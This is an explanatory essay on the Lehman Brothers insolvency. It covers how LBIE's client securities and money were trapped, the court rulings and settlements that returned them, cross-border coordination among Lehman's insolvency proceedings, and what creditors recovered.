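The German moratorium is the hardest to judge. None of the Frankfurt bank's regulatory ratios changed between 14 and 15 September, and nearly a month later the government was still telling the Bundestag that the bank was not insolvent. Its depositors could not withdraw their money. They included German public health, pension and accident insurers with about €565 million in deposits, which a deposit protection fund covered. But the bank's managers had said it could not continue alone. It expected heavy losses on what Lehman companies in America and Britain owed it,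 and did not think the securities it held as collateral would cover the debts. Without a moratorium, the first creditors to ask for their money would probably have got all of it, and the rest would have borne the losses. The government said it wanted to share what was left equally among all creditors and to stop unsuspecting customers from paying in more. BaFin probably brought the bank's failure forward by a few days at most.

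Singapore's exchange, SGX, suspended a Lehman company that was still meeting its obligations to the clearing houses, so the order took new business away from a company that had not yet failed. Its existing customers seem to have fared well. SGX reported that by Friday the company's securities trades had settled, its customers' derivatives were with other brokers, and it owed the clearing houses nothing.

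Hong Kong's notices may have done more harm. A broker barred from completing transactions cannot settle its trades, so the notices could have caused the default that the clearing house declared the same day. The broker may also have been unable to pay already. The published notices do not give the time of day, which would help determine which explanation is right.

Japan's Ministry of Finance responded to the agency's business suspension order by suspending the company's status as a special participant in the government bond market for the same period (*国債市場特別参加者の資格の停止について*, 2008). But the company was about to go to court anyway, and it could still finish old contracts and return customers' property.

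The Japanese order required the company to keep enough assets in Japan to cover its local debts. Overseas creditors, including other Lehman companies, had no such protection, whereas the German moratorium did not distinguish between creditors by location. The Japanese order did not reduce what the company owned, so it affected how creditors would share the losses more than how large the losses were.

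## Client assets trapped in London

LBIE was one of the depositors shut out of Lehman's Frankfurt bank, where it had put about $1 billion of its clients' cash. It held far more for its clients in shares, bonds and other securities. On 15 September 2008 its records showed over $35 billion of client assets, according to PwC's *Circular in relation to a proposed Claim Resolution Agreement*, a November 2009 offer to those clients. In principle the securities were safe because they belonged to the clients rather than to LBIE, but most clients waited more than a year to get anything back, and some waited five years.

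### What a prime broker does with a client's securities

Many of these clients were hedge funds, private investment funds that often trade with borrowed money. A prime broker carries out a hedge fund's trades, looks after its securities, and lends it money and securities, so the fund can trade around the world without joining dozens of exchanges. LBIE had about 500 hedge fund clients, which together ran over 1,300 funds.

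LBIE held securities in custody, meaning it looked after them for clients who still owned them. Under English law it held them on trust, which should have kept them out of reach of its own creditors. LBIE generally kept them with other institutions, including other Lehman companies, in 738 accounts across 80 markets. The accounts usually pooled many clients' holdings, so a client might own 1,000 of the 50,000 shares in an account without any particular 1,000 being set aside for it.

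When a prime broker lends to a fund, it takes the fund's securities as collateral. The contract often lets the broker reuse them, for example by lending them to another firm or pledging them for a loan of its own. This practice, called rehypothecation, lets the broker borrow cheaply and so charge the fund less. But once LBIE had passed a client's shares on, the client generally no longer owned them and had only LBIE's promise to return equivalent ones. After 15 September that promise was an unsecured claim, backed by no particular property and ranked with LBIE's other ordinary debts.

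Suppose a fund has $100 million of securities with LBIE and no debts. LBIE has lent $30 million of them to other firms. Another $30 million are American shares, which LBIE holds through LBI in New York. The remaining $40 million are European shares in LBIE's client accounts at outside banks.

The fund still owns the European shares but must wait while the administrators check that nobody else has a claim to them. It has lost ownership of the securities that LBIE lent out, and has an unsecured claim for $30 million instead. It should still be entitled to the American shares or their value, but LBIE's administrators cannot return either until LBI's trustee hands it over under American law.

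Suppose the fund had also borrowed $20 million from LBIE. The administrators could subtract the loan from the $30 million that LBIE owed for the reused securities, leaving an unsecured claim of $10 million. A fund therefore stood to lose little from reuse if it had borrowed about as much as LBIE had reused. The funds most at risk had borrowed little but had signed contracts that allowed a lot of reuse.

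In September 2008, nobody could have divided a real fund's holdings this neatly. PwC found that LBIE had reused some securities as the contracts allowed and may have reused others beyond an agreed limit. LBIE had also mistakenly recorded some in its own main account without lending them to anyone. A client might still own securities in that last group, but the administrators first had to identify them.

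### Why the administrators could not simply hand the securities back

LBIE's systems recorded a trade as complete on the day it was due, whether or not the securities and the money had changed hands. This does little harm when nearly every trade goes through, but LBIE's 140,000 or so failed trades left many false entries in its books. If a fund had agreed to buy 1,000 shares for delivery that Monday, LBIE's books might show the shares in the fund's account even though the seller had never delivered them. The administrators had to find and reverse such entries before they could tell what each client owned.

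The administrators also had to check LBIE's books against the records of the depots, the institutions where it kept securities. LBIE had over 11,000 different securities at 97 depots. By late October 2008 the administrators had found more than 3,555 mismatches, worth $2.1 billion. A year later they had finished comparing the records for the depots they controlled, and put the shortfall there at about $300 million. LBIE's records were therefore unreliable, but most of the securities in those depots existed.

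The administrators could not do the same for securities that other Lehman companies held. In October 2008, PwC reported that data on certain positions in the United States and Asia had "not been forthcoming". By then, LBIE had lost most of its access to the group's shared systems. At the end of September 2009, $7.5 billion of client assets were still outside the administrators' control, including those at LBI and Lehman's Japanese company.

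Lehman companies abroad could have claims even on securities that the administrators held. Many contracts let any Lehman company treat a client's securities as collateral for whatever the client owed it. A fund that owed money to a Lehman company in Hong Kong might therefore have pledged the shares it kept in London, and LBIE's books would not show this. The administrators wrote to the main Lehman companies to ask about such debts. Some did not reply, but that did not cancel any claims they had. The administrators were still resolving such claims from the Hong Kong company in 2014.

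Clients were slow to reply too. The administrators wrote to more than 1,700 clients who might have property at LBIE, and by the end of May 2009 only about 950 had answered, according to The Hedge Fund Journal's *Wrapping Up Lehman* (2009). The administrators could be liable if they gave shares to one fund and another later proved that it owned them.

They therefore asked clients to promise to cover any loss if a rival claim succeeded. In most cases a third party, such as a bank, had to back the promise. Few clients could meet these terms. With the High Court's approval, a committee advised on which clients should come first, and by November 2009 the administrators had returned an estimated $13.3 billion to about 81 clients. In August 2009, The Hedge Fund Journal wrote that "virtually all" of the assets of LBIE's prime brokerage customers were still trapped. That seems too strong by value,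 since $13.3 billion was 38% of the total, but it was accurate for the typical client.

### Clients go to court

RAB Capital, a London investment firm, went to court within a week of LBIE's failure. RAB and one of its funds wanted a judge to hold a hearing that Friday and tell the administrators what to do about RAB's securities, because RAB needed an answer before 1 October. In the High Court's *RAB Capital Plc & Anor v Lehman Brothers International (Europe)* (2008), Mr Justice Morgan refused the request. He accepted that the securities appeared "overwhelmingly" to be RAB's, but it was the administrators' job to sort out such claims, and he feared that RAB's case would be "the first of very very many".

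His other reason was that the securities were very probably in New York with LBI, which had gone into liquidation three days earlier. LBIE had already asked for them back but had not received them. Even if RAB won an order against LBIE, it might have to start again in New York under a different legal system.

*Collateral Trapped Is Collateral Damage In The Wake Of The Lehman Brothers* (2008), by the law firm Morrison & Foerster, describes four American funds that had the reverse problem. They had lodged their securities with LBI in New York, and LBI had passed the securities to LBIE, which lent the funds money. Around 12 September the funds arranged for another bank to repay their loans and take over most of the securities. The transfer was due on 16 September, one day after LBIE failed.

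RAB had already lost, so these funds asked only for information about their securities and when they might get them back. They said they would probably have to close without it. They also said at least four companies whose securities they held would probably collapse because the funds could not vote on rescue plans. The administrators answered that LBIE had been entitled to reuse the securities, that other clients might have claims on them, and that the funds were trying to jump the queue.

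On 24 November Mr Justice Blackburne refused the application. He said the administrators could not do their job if they were "at the beck and call of each and every creditor", and that the court would interfere only if they behaved improperly. Both judges had a good reason to refuse, because over a thousand clients had similar claims and the administrators could not have investigated them all at once. But the administrators did not yet have a procedure for settling the claims together.

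In July 2009 the administrators proposed a scheme of arrangement, an English procedure in which a company's creditors vote on a compromise. If enough of them agree and the court approves, the compromise binds everyone, including those who voted against it. This scheme would have needed the support of more than half of the creditors voting, and those supporters would have had to hold over 75% of the claims by value. Clients would have had until about the end of the year to submit claims, after which the administrators could have divided up the securities without worrying that someone new would appear. They expected the scheme to cover more than 1,000 clients and about $13 billion of property.

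The court first had to decide whether it had the power to approve such a scheme. PwC (2009) reports that GLG Partners, a hedge fund manager representing a working group of creditors, argued in favour, and that the London Investment Banking Association argued against. Mr Justice Blackburne ruled on 21 August that he did not have the power. The Court of Appeal unanimously upheld his ruling on 6 November.

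The judges reasoned that a scheme can change what a company owes its creditors, even those who vote against it, but not clients' rights over their own property. LBIE held these securities on trust, so they belonged to the clients and a majority could not vote them away, as the insurance law blog InsureReinsure explains. The law firm Mayer Brown (2010) considered the decision critical for everyone who relies on English trusts to keep their property safe. However, the decision also meant that clients who wanted their property back quickly could be delayed by others who would not agree or had not been found.

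During the appeal, the administrators had been preparing an alternative, the Claim Resolution Agreement. They offered it to clients on 24 November 2009, and it would bind only those who signed. Signatories had until 26 February 2010 to submit their claims. They agreed on how to value and net off their trades with LBIE, and gave up any claim to securities that the administrators returned to another signatory. As a result, signatories no longer had to provide the promises and guarantees that had put most clients off.

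Clients who did not sign the agreement could still claim the same securities, so the administrators required at least 90% of the clients with claims to securities under their control to accept. They reached that level and declared the agreement effective on 29 December, according to PwC's *Client Assets Update* (2009). The Lawyer's *Linklaters advises on deal to return assets to Lehman clients* (2010) reported that the administrators expected to return more than $11 billion under the agreement. The voluntary agreement took effect around the date when claims would have been due under the compulsory scheme, so the legal defeat probably delayed most clients by only a few months.

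### Who shares the client money

British rules also required LBIE to hold clients' cash on trust and keep it separate from its own. A firm could pay clients' cash straight into separate accounts, but LBIE used a permitted alternative in which the cash first went into LBIE's own bank accounts. Each day its staff calculated how much client money it should have held at the close of the previous day and moved that amount into separate accounts. They last did this on the morning of Friday, 12 September, so client money that arrived later that day was probably still mixed with LBIE's own when it failed.

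When a firm fails, its client money is pooled under the rules, and each client gets a share in proportion to what the firm should have held for them. If the pool is 10% short, each client loses 10%. LBIE had deposited about half of its separated client money with a bank in Frankfurt, and PwC's *Lehman Brothers International (Europe) (in Administration) Client Money* (2008) warned clients early on that the pool might fall short as a result. The bank went into insolvency proceedings on 12 November. By mid-December the administrators had recovered about $1.0 billion of the $2.1 billion that LBIE had separated, according to PwC's *Market update on Client Money* (2008).

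A bigger problem was that LBIE had separated far too little client money. The law firm Clifford Chance's *Supreme Court decision on Lehman client money opens the door for recovery* (2012) reports that other Lehman companies alone claimed over $3 billion of client money for which LBIE had set nothing aside. Clients whose money LBIE had separated wanted to keep that pool to themselves, while those whose money it had wrongly left in its own accounts wanted a share.

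If LBIE had correctly separated $2.17 billion for one set of clients, they could hope to get all of it back once the Frankfurt bank paid. But if the other Lehman companies' $3 billion of claims were also valid and everyone shared the money, it would have to cover over $5 billion of claims, and each client would get at most 42 cents in the dollar from it, even if the Frankfurt bank repaid everything.

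The case reached the UK Supreme Court, which ruled on assumed facts on 29 February 2012. Client protection at LBIE had fallen short "on a truly spectacular scale", according to the press summary of *In the matter of Lehman Brothers International (Europe) (In Administration)* (2012). All five judges agreed that LBIE held client money on trust from the moment the money arrived. A three-to-two majority also decided that clients could share in the pool even if LBIE had never separated their money, and that the pool included any client money identifiable in LBIE's own accounts.

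The majority reasoned that the rules were meant to protect all clients, and that this protection should not depend on whether the firm followed them. UKSC Blog's *Case comment in the matter of Lehman Brothers International Europe* notes that the ruling spared clients whose money LBIE had not separated from having to trace it through LBIE's accounts. However, clients whose money LBIE had handled correctly had to share the cost of its mistakes with other clients' money. The administrators also had to look for client money in LBIE's own accounts before they could work out the size of the pool.

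With hindsight, the ruling probably affected when clients got their money more than how much they got. A client left out of the pool should have had an unsecured claim on LBIE, and LBIE had paid such claims in full by April 2014. Nobody could rely on that in February 2012, when unsecured creditors had not yet received any payment.

### The securities in New York

LBI kept LBIE's clients' securities in omnibus accounts, which are shared accounts that do not identify the individual clients. LBI said its books showed only that the property belonged to customers of LBIE. LBI's trustee therefore treated LBIE as the customer. He rejected some claims that LBIE's clients had filed with him directly, because he thought they should go through LBIE. A fund in this position had to wait for the trustee in New York to pay LBIE's insolvency official in London, who would then have to work out the fund's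 share.

LBI also outlasted LBIE by four days. Clients' claims on LBIE dated from 15 September, but American law set 19 September as the valuation date for customers' claims on LBI. When LBIE failed, LBI still had over 195,000 trades to settle for LBIE and its clients, and it settled most of them that week, according to PwC's *Information Memorandum in relation to a proposed Omnibus Settlement Agreement and Resolution*, a February 2013 offer to about 300 hedge funds.

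LBI changed what was in the accounts as it completed the trades. When a client had sold shares that LBIE had lent out, the normal practice was to recall them. That week, LBI sometimes used another LBIE client's shares instead. As a result, the accounts ended up with too few of some securities and too many of others, or too much cash. LBI's staff may have had little choice if they wanted to complete the trades. The Fed's lending helped LBI's own customers, but it also gave LBI four more days to mix up the property of LBIE's clients.

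LBIE filed its claim in January 2009. In May 2011 the trustee offered a list of securities and $2.2 billion in cash, but did not say which of the securities he had. The administrators objected, and the two sides were due to go to trial in April 2013 but settled instead. PR Newswire's *Lehman Brothers Inc. and Lehman Brothers International (Europe) Announce Agreement in Principle* gives the October 2012 terms, under which LBI would accept about $7.5 billion of the $15.1 billion that LBIE had claimed for its clients, at September 2008 prices. The gap between those figures overstates LBIE's loss, because the $15.1 billion included some items that LBIE had also claimed for itself and others that it had added as a precaution. PwC judged the settlement to be close in total value to what the clients were owed.

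The settlement still gave LBIE different securities from the ones its clients had owned, and the administrators had no precedent for dividing them. They proposed to sell everything and share the cash according to each client's "best claim", the higher of the values of its securities on 19 September 2008 and 30 November 2012.

Suppose two clients each had $30 million of securities at LBI in 2008. By November 2012, the first client's securities had risen to $45 million and the second's had fallen to $20 million. Their best claims are $45 million and $30 million, a total of $75 million, but the securities are worth only $65 million. Each client therefore gets about 87% of its best claim, which is $39 million for the first and $26 million for the second. The method moves $6 million from the first client to the second. The second client would also get an unsecured claim on LBIE for the remaining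 $4 million of its 2008 value, although the administrators capped all such claims at $200 million in total.

A client whose securities had risen might have done better in court, but it would have faced years of appeals. PwC's *An innovative and consensual approach to settle c$9bn claims* reports that clients with 95% of the best claims by value accepted the settlement. The administrators sold over 90% of the portfolio by value within four days. On 26 September 2013 they paid out $7.8 billion, and they expected clients to eventually receive more than 100% of their best claims. They had earlier predicted only that payments would probably exceed 90%. Rising share prices in 2013 probably explain much of the difference.

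Pooled accounts, the reuse of client securities and failed trades would have delayed the return of clients' assets even if LBIE had kept everything in Britain. Splitting the assets between countries added further delay, which was longest for securities held through LBI. By February 2013 the administrators had returned most of the client securities that LBIE held outside the Lehman group, but clients had received nothing for those at LBI.

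### What clients got back

*LBIE Final Report October 2025* (Grant, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) states that the administrators had returned over £23 billion of client securities, investments and money by the time LBIE's administration ended on 8 October 2025. Unsecured creditors received full repayment plus interest. The table below applies these results to the fund with $100 million of securities and no debts.

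| Part of the fund's holdings | Its legal position after LBIE failed | When it was paid | What it recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million in LBIE's client accounts at outside banks | The fund's own property | Probably between 2010 and early 2013 | Mostly the same securities, at their new market value, less costs |
| $30 million that LBIE had reused | Unsecured claim on LBIE | November 2012 to April 2014, with interest in July 2018 | 100 pence in the pound, plus interest |
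| $30 million held through LBI | Claim on LBI's customer property, through LBIE | From September 2013 | Cash, expected to exceed 100% of its best claim |

Going by the dates and rates in Grant, Kelly and colleagues' *LBIE 33rd progress report*, the fund would have been paid 25.2%, 43.3%, 23.7% and finally 7.8% of its claim for the reused securities. At the 2008 exchange rate, the first payment would have been about $7.6 million.

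A client repaid "100 pence in the pound" could still be worse off. LBIE's administrators converted dollar claims into sterling at the September 2008 exchange rate, and the pound was worth fewer dollars when they paid. A fund that kept its accounts in dollars therefore got back less than it was owed, before interest, and the Supreme Court later refused to let creditors claim the difference, according to PwC. Unsecured creditors also missed any rise in the price of the securities that LBIE had reused, while owners got their securities back with the dividends paid in the meantime and took any gain or loss in price.

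Most clients who kept their claims ended up losing little value compared with what people feared in 2008. Losing access to their assets was much worse. For months or years, funds could not sell falling shares, borrow against them, or use them to raise cash for investors who wanted to leave. A fund holding shares that fell by half in the winter of 2008 and had recovered by 2012 would seem to have lost nothing, but it might have had to close if it needed cash in between.

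The dividends and interest clients received did not compensate them for this. Those who signed the Claim Resolution Agreement also gave up certain claims for consequential losses, such as profits they missed while they could not trade.

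## Separate insolvency proceedings and the attempt to coordinate them

The settlement that released LBIE's securities in New York was one of many that Lehman companies had to negotiate with each other. More than 75 insolvency proceedings for Lehman companies opened in about 16 jurisdictions, according to the United Nations' trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2009), and no court had authority over all of them.

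### Why there were so many

Insolvency law treats each company separately, so each failed Lehman company needed its own proceeding. Twenty-three of them, including LBHI, went through Chapter 11 in the same New York court, but each kept its own assets and creditors.

The law also differed by type of business. In the United States alone, separate regimes covered ordinary companies, the broker-dealer LBI, Lehman's banks and its insurance subsidiaries, according to *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers* (2014), by the New York Fed economists Fleming and Sarkar. The paper also says that more than eighty foreign jurisdictions were involved, but that figure is probably the number of proceedings, since the paper counts Lehman subsidiaries in only 21 countries.

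Separate proceedings protected creditors who had chosen carefully which Lehman company to deal with. Two of Lehman's derivatives subsidiaries had their own capital and AAA credit ratings, so a cautious client could trade with them without relying much on LBHI. By March 2014, these subsidiaries' creditors had recovered everything, while LBHI's senior creditors had received about 27%. If a court had pooled all of Lehman's assets, those clients would have shared the losses of companies they had deliberately avoided.

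English law requires a company's administrators to act in the interests of that company's creditors as a whole, and the people running LBHI in bankruptcy had a similar duty to LBHI's creditors. If LBIE's administrators had dropped a doubtful $1 billion claim on LBI to save both companies three years in court, the two sets of creditors might have been better off in total, but LBIE's creditors could have complained that the administrators had given away their money. The Basel Committee recognised this conflict, and in March 2010 it judged that coordination among the Lehman proceedings had been "limited, at best".

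Within one country, a higher court or the legislature can settle such conflicts. Herring points out that nobody can do this between countries, and that what a creditor gets can depend on which country's rules apply. For example, countries differ on set-off, which lets someone who owes money to a failed firm and is also owed money by it subtract one debt from the other. When the Bank of Credit and Commerce International failed, American law allowed set-off only between debts in the same currency on the books of the same company. British law allowed it across currencies and across branches in different countries, and in Luxembourg it was up to the judge.

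### One debt, three claims

LBHI held the group's cash and guaranteed many of its subsidiaries' debts, so the companies had enormous claims on each other. Suppose a Lehman subsidiary owes an outside bank $100 million on swaps, which are contracts to exchange payments that depend on interest rates or other prices. LBHI has guaranteed the debt. The subsidiary has also lent LBHI $100 million of spare cash.

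When both companies fail, the bank can claim $100 million from the subsidiary and the same $100 million from LBHI under the guarantee. The subsidiary can claim $100 million from LBHI on the IOU. These claims total $300 million, although the group owes outsiders only $100 million.

Now suppose that LBHI can pay 20 cents in the dollar and the subsidiary has $40 million of other assets. LBHI pays $20 million to the bank and $20 million to the subsidiary. The subsidiary now has $60 million and pays it all to the bank, which gets $80 million in total. But if LBHI persuades a court that the cash it received from the subsidiary was a dividend and not a loan, the IOU disappears and the bank gets only $60 million. A dispute between two Lehman companies over how to classify a transfer could therefore cost the bank $20 million.

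If the subsidiary instead has $90 million of other assets, LBHI's payment brings its total to $110 million. The bank needs only $80 million of that to be repaid in full. The remaining $30 million goes to LBHI, $20 million to reimburse it for honouring the guarantee and $10 million because it owns the subsidiary. Each company's payments depend on what the other pays, so neither can finish its calculations alone.

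Similarly, after LBIE had paid its creditors in full with interest, it paid dividends of £244 million in 2020 and 2021 to the British Lehman company that owned its shares, according to PwC.

The real claims were far larger and harder to untangle. LBHI had guaranteed most of the group's derivatives contracts, which covered about 1.7 million trades with more than 10,000 trading partners. Creditors filed 67,000 claims against the American companies, worth $1.16 trillion. By mid-2011 the companies had removed duplicate, inflated and invalid claims, which reduced the total to $764 billion. Fleming and Sarkar calculate that $214 billion of the remainder, or 28%, still counted the same debts more than once. This included $83 billion in outsiders' claims on LBHI's guarantees, $72 billion in Lehman companies' claims on guarantees, and $59 billion in Lehman companies' direct claims on each other.

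Because LBIE had lent and borrowed heavily within the group, other Lehman companies were probably among its largest creditors as well as its largest debtors. An insolvency official who disputes a claim has to hold back enough money to pay it in case the claim succeeds. A dispute between two Lehman companies could therefore delay payments to outside creditors.

### The 2009 Protocol

Courts and insolvency officials in different countries sometimes sign a protocol, an agreement on how to run connected cases. The earliest example in UNCITRAL's collection dates from 1908, when English and Indian officials agreed to treat a dead merchant's two firms as one and share the assets proportionally among all the creditors. In 2009, American and Canadian courts approved a single plan for the door manufacturer Masonite, which finished reorganising in 85 days. But each case involved only two countries.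 Masonite was also a continuing business that its creditors could agree to save, whereas Lehman's officials were mostly dividing up losses.

LBHI began discussing a protocol with foreign officials about a month after it filed for bankruptcy. On 26 May 2009, representatives of Lehman companies in the United States, Hong Kong, Singapore, Australia, Germany, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the Cross-Border Insolvency Protocol for the Lehman Brothers Group of Companies, according to *Caught in the Corporate Web* (2009), an article by the American law firm Morgan Lewis. The New York court approved it on 17 June.

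Lists of the other signatories differ. InvestmentNews' *Lehman bankruptcy hits stumbling block* includes Japan and Switzerland. But The Royal Gazette's *Lehman strikes protocol agreement for dealing with foreign entities*, a Reuters report on the June hearing, says LBHI's lawyer Richard Krasnow told the court that Japan and Switzerland had not yet signed. Krasnow is probably the better source for who had signed by then.

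The Protocol called for the officials to share information, preserve assets, notify each other of important steps and respect each other's courts. It also covered communication between the courts and between creditors' committees. A creditor who filed the same claim in several countries could not collect more than the full debt. The Protocol set out a way to resolve disputes over claims between Lehman companies, and any two companies could also make a separate agreement. Officials who could not or would not sign the Protocol could still follow it.

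Nobody could enforce the Protocol. According to UNCITRAL, it was a statement of intentions and guidelines because the laws of the countries involved differed too much. Krasnow told the New York court that even conclusions reached under the Protocol might need the court's approval later.

Morgan Lewis complained that the Protocol helped officials more than creditors. Suppose a firm owes $1 million to one Lehman company and is owed $1 million by another. It has to pay its own debt in full now, then wait years for a fraction of what it is owed. The firm would prefer to cancel one debt against the other, but the first Lehman company's creditors would then lose $1 million to pay the second company's debt. The Protocol could not have allowed this without giving up the separation between companies that its signatories had a duty to protect.

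### Why LBIE's administrators stayed out

The administrators of LBIE, the most important foreign company in the group, refused to sign. In April 2009 they told LBIE's creditors that such a broad arrangement "could potentially place a very significant burden on LBIE", InvestmentNews reports. City A.M.'s *PwC in fight with US firms over Lehman* says that PwC wanted to follow local rules, while the American side wanted common procedures for all creditors.

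The administrator Anthony Lomas gave a further reason for not signing in The Independent's *Untangling Lehman's assets*. He accepted that the Protocol was not binding, but thought signing would create "moral obligations" that could interfere with his duty to LBIE's own creditors and clients. He was also still angry about the hurried sale to Barclays, which had left the American companies without vital information.

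Krasnow called the refusal a "showstopper". Judge James Peck, who was overseeing the American bankruptcies, told LBIE's lawyers that their position "appears to be getting in the way of a global initiative". The other officials still arranged a first meeting in London for July and invited LBIE.

Lomas had a reasonable argument, because LBIE held records that many other Lehman companies wanted, and its creditors would have paid much of the cost of sharing them. But LBIE also needed information from New York and Asia that it had struggled to get since October 2008. A non-binding agreement would have given its administrators another way to ask for that information and still let them refuse requests that cost too much.

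LBIE's administrators were willing to cooperate with one company at a time. According to Hughes Hubbard's *Lehman Brothers U.K. Claims*, LBI's trustee agreed to a procedure under which LBIE filed one claim for more than 1,100 hedge fund clients, and his lawyers negotiated a separate protocol with LBIE about the legal questions. It is hard to tell how much the wider Protocol achieved, because the largest disputes involving LBIE ended in bilateral settlements that the companies could have made without it.

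### One contract, two answers

No protocol could help when two courts read the same contract differently. The clearest example involved Perpetual, an Australian trustee company that held notes for investors, and a London subsidiary of Bank of New York Mellon (BNY).

Lehman had arranged for a shell company to sell the notes and buy safe securities with the proceeds. The shell company also had a swap with Lehman Brothers Special Financing (LBSF), Lehman's largest derivatives subsidiary. BNY held the securities as collateral for both the noteholders and LBSF. LBSF had first claim on the collateral unless it defaulted, in which case the noteholders moved ahead of it. Lawyers call this provision a flip clause because it reverses the order of payment.

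Suppose BNY sells the collateral for $70 million, LBSF claims $50 million, and the noteholders claim $100 million. If LBSF is paid first, it gets $50 million and the noteholders get $20 million. If the noteholders are paid first, they get all $70 million and LBSF gets nothing.

The English High Court upheld the clause in July 2009. English law bars contract terms that take property away from a company because it becomes insolvent, but the court decided that this clause did not do that. The Court of Appeal agreed that November. LBSF's priority had always depended on it not defaulting, and the noteholders' money had paid for the collateral.

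In New York, Judge Peck reached the opposite conclusion on 25 January 2010. American law generally cancels contract terms that reduce a company's rights if it files for bankruptcy. He ruled that the flip clause was such a term and that enforcing it would also violate the automatic stay, the ban on taking a bankrupt company's property. Swaps have some exemptions from these rules, but he held that the exemptions did not cover this clause. LBSF had filed for bankruptcy more than two weeks after LBHI, but he allowed it to rely on LBHI's earlier filing.

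BNY now could not obey the English court without violating American law. Judge Peck knew this and delayed a formal order while he communicated with the High Court. The parties then settled, which ended their appeals in both countries. The UK Supreme Court still took up the question in a related case and upheld the clause in July 2011. Because of the settlement, no higher American court reviewed Judge Peck's ruling, and Fleming and Sarkar note that the resulting uncertainty could affect the credit ratings of similar investments.

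American courts later changed direction. In June 2016 Judge Shelley Chapman, of the same New York bankruptcy court, ruled against LBSF in a case about 44 similar deals. LBSF wanted to recover about $1 billion paid to noteholders and others, but she held that the exemption for swaps protected the payments. A federal appeals court upheld the result in August 2020, relying on that exemption.

The two countries therefore reached similar results, for different reasons, eleven years after the first English ruling. In the meantime, LBSF could cite Judge Peck's decision when negotiating with other investors, and it probably got some money for its creditors that noteholders would have kept under English law.

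The courts also disagreed about a term in the standard derivatives contract that lets one party stop paying while the other is in default. In September 2009 Judge Peck ordered Metavante, an American technology company, to resume paying LBSF on an interest rate swap. In 2012 the English Court of Appeal held that the same term allowed LBIE's trading partners to withhold payment for as long as LBIE's default continued. PwC reports that LBIE won an English ruling in 2021 in its efforts to recover money from such firms.

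Cooperation was easier when the law provided a procedure for it. Under Chapter 15 of the US Bankruptcy Code, an American court can recognise a foreign insolvency proceeding and help enforce it. The US Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York recognised LBIE's proceeding in 2018, in its *Order Recognizing Foreign Proceeding and Granting Related Relief*. By then, LBIE had repaid its ordinary creditors and was distributing a surplus.

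### The 2011 plan

The American companies still had to decide how much LBHI's creditors should get from its subsidiaries. Their first plan, filed in March 2010, kept every company separate. Under the plan, another Lehman company's claims would count only if that company treated the American companies' claims in the same way. The law firm Katten thought this condition was aimed at the foreign companies.

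Keeping the Lehman companies' assets separate hurt LBHI's bondholders. Most of them could claim only against LBHI, while banks with guaranteed swaps could claim against both LBHI and a subsidiary. In December 2010 a group of LBHI's creditors proposed pooling the assets, a step called substantive consolidation. This would cancel guarantees and debts between the companies, so the $300 million of claims in the earlier example would shrink to $100 million. The group also wanted to include some foreign companies, though a New York court would have struggled to make foreign officials hand over those companies' assets.

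In April 2011 another group of creditors filed a plan that opposed pooling (Non-Consolidation Plan Proponents, *Disclosure Statement for the Joint Chapter 11 Plan*, 2011). The American companies then negotiated a compromise. Each company would remain separate, but creditors of several subsidiaries would give 20% to 30% of their own payments to LBHI's creditors. If the bank in the earlier example had been due $60 million from the subsidiary, it would have given up $12 million to $18 million.

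This departed from the usual order of payment, and creditors who had carefully chosen which Lehman subsidiary to deal with could feel cheated. In return, they avoided years of litigation over pooling, which might have cost them more. The court confirmed the plan on 6 December 2011, and the first payments went out on 17 April 2012.

The plan also gave the largest banks a standard method for valuing their swaps, because banks had an incentive to choose prices that favoured them. Before its contracts with Lehman ended, Nomura appeared to owe Lehman $484 million, but it later calculated that Lehman owed it $217 million. Lehman attributed the difference of roughly $700 million to a change of valuation method.

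The New York court could not impose the plan on foreign companies, which had to settle separately. In February 2013 LBHI, LBI and LBIE announced agreements resolving their claims on each other. PwC's *Lehman Brothers Holdings Inc, Lehman Brothers Inc and Lehman Brothers International (Europe)* (2013) notes that the deal between LBI and LBIE needed approval from courts in New York and London. LBIE had sought $24 billion from LBI. It accepted a $9 billion customer claim and a $4 billion unsecured claim, as Financier Worldwide's *Lehman brokerage finalises $44bn worth of settlements* reports.

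Claims against LBIE shrank even more. Lehman's Zurich company reduced its claim from about $8.4 billion to $0.5 billion, and another affiliate cut its claim from £7.65 billion to £0.06 billion. Such large reductions suggest that officials had filed the highest figures they could defend, which their duties gave them reason to do. LBIE no longer had to hold back money for the full amounts, which probably helped it make its largest payment to creditors that June.

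### What creditors recovered and what the process cost

The table uses figures from Fleming and Sarkar for the American companies and from PwC for LBIE.

| Creditors | Share of accepted claims paid by spring 2014 |
|---|---|
| LBHI's senior unsecured creditors | 26.9% |
| Outsiders with senior claims on LBHI's guarantees | 16.7% |
| LBHI's subordinated creditors, who ranked last | 0% |
| LBSF's unsecured creditors | About 31% |
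| Unsecured creditors of three smaller American derivatives companies | 100% |
| LBIE's unsecured creditors | 100% |

The American companies originally expected to pay outside creditors about 21% of $362 billion. By March 2014 they had paid 28% of their unsecured claims, although some of that money went to other Lehman companies. Creditors of failed financial firms recovered an average of 59% between 1982 and 1999, and recoveries are typically 15 to 22 percentage points lower in bad times. LBHI's 27% was poor even by that standard, but the company was still making payments.

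The 2011 plan allowed $3.2 billion for administrative expenses and $3.1 billion for operating costs from 2011 onwards. Together these came to 7.5% of the $84 billion that the American companies expected to recover. That share does not include all the costs of the first two years. Fleming and Sarkar found the total hard to work out because Lehman reported its fees in different documents under changing categories. Accountancy Age reported that PwC's fees in London passed £50 million in the first 14 weeks.

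### Did poor preparation cost $75 billion?

Lehman had barely prepared for bankruptcy. In August 2008 it decided against hiring bankruptcy lawyers, and it didn't hire any until 10 September. On 14 September, its managers were still considering a six-month wind-down. When LBHI filed the next morning, it had few of the usual requests ready for the judge, such as permission to keep using its bank accounts.

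Lehman's managers feared that planning for bankruptcy would help to cause it. Their concern was reasonable, since Lehman borrowed huge sums for very short periods and its lenders might have left if they had learned of the planning. A secret plan might have avoided this, but an early, orderly filing may have been harder to arrange than it looks in hindsight.

The $75 billion estimate came from Alvarez & Marsal, the restructuring firm that took over running LBHI after it filed. The Wall Street Journal reported the firm's analysis in December 2008, and Valukas later cited the figure. The firm compared what happened with an orderly bankruptcy, in which Lehman would have had time to sell assets and wind down its derivatives. The estimate calls for some caution because the comparison also made the firm's own task look harder. The firm estimated that the sudden filing cost *as much as* $75 billion,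 which does not support the claim that the loss was *at least* that much.

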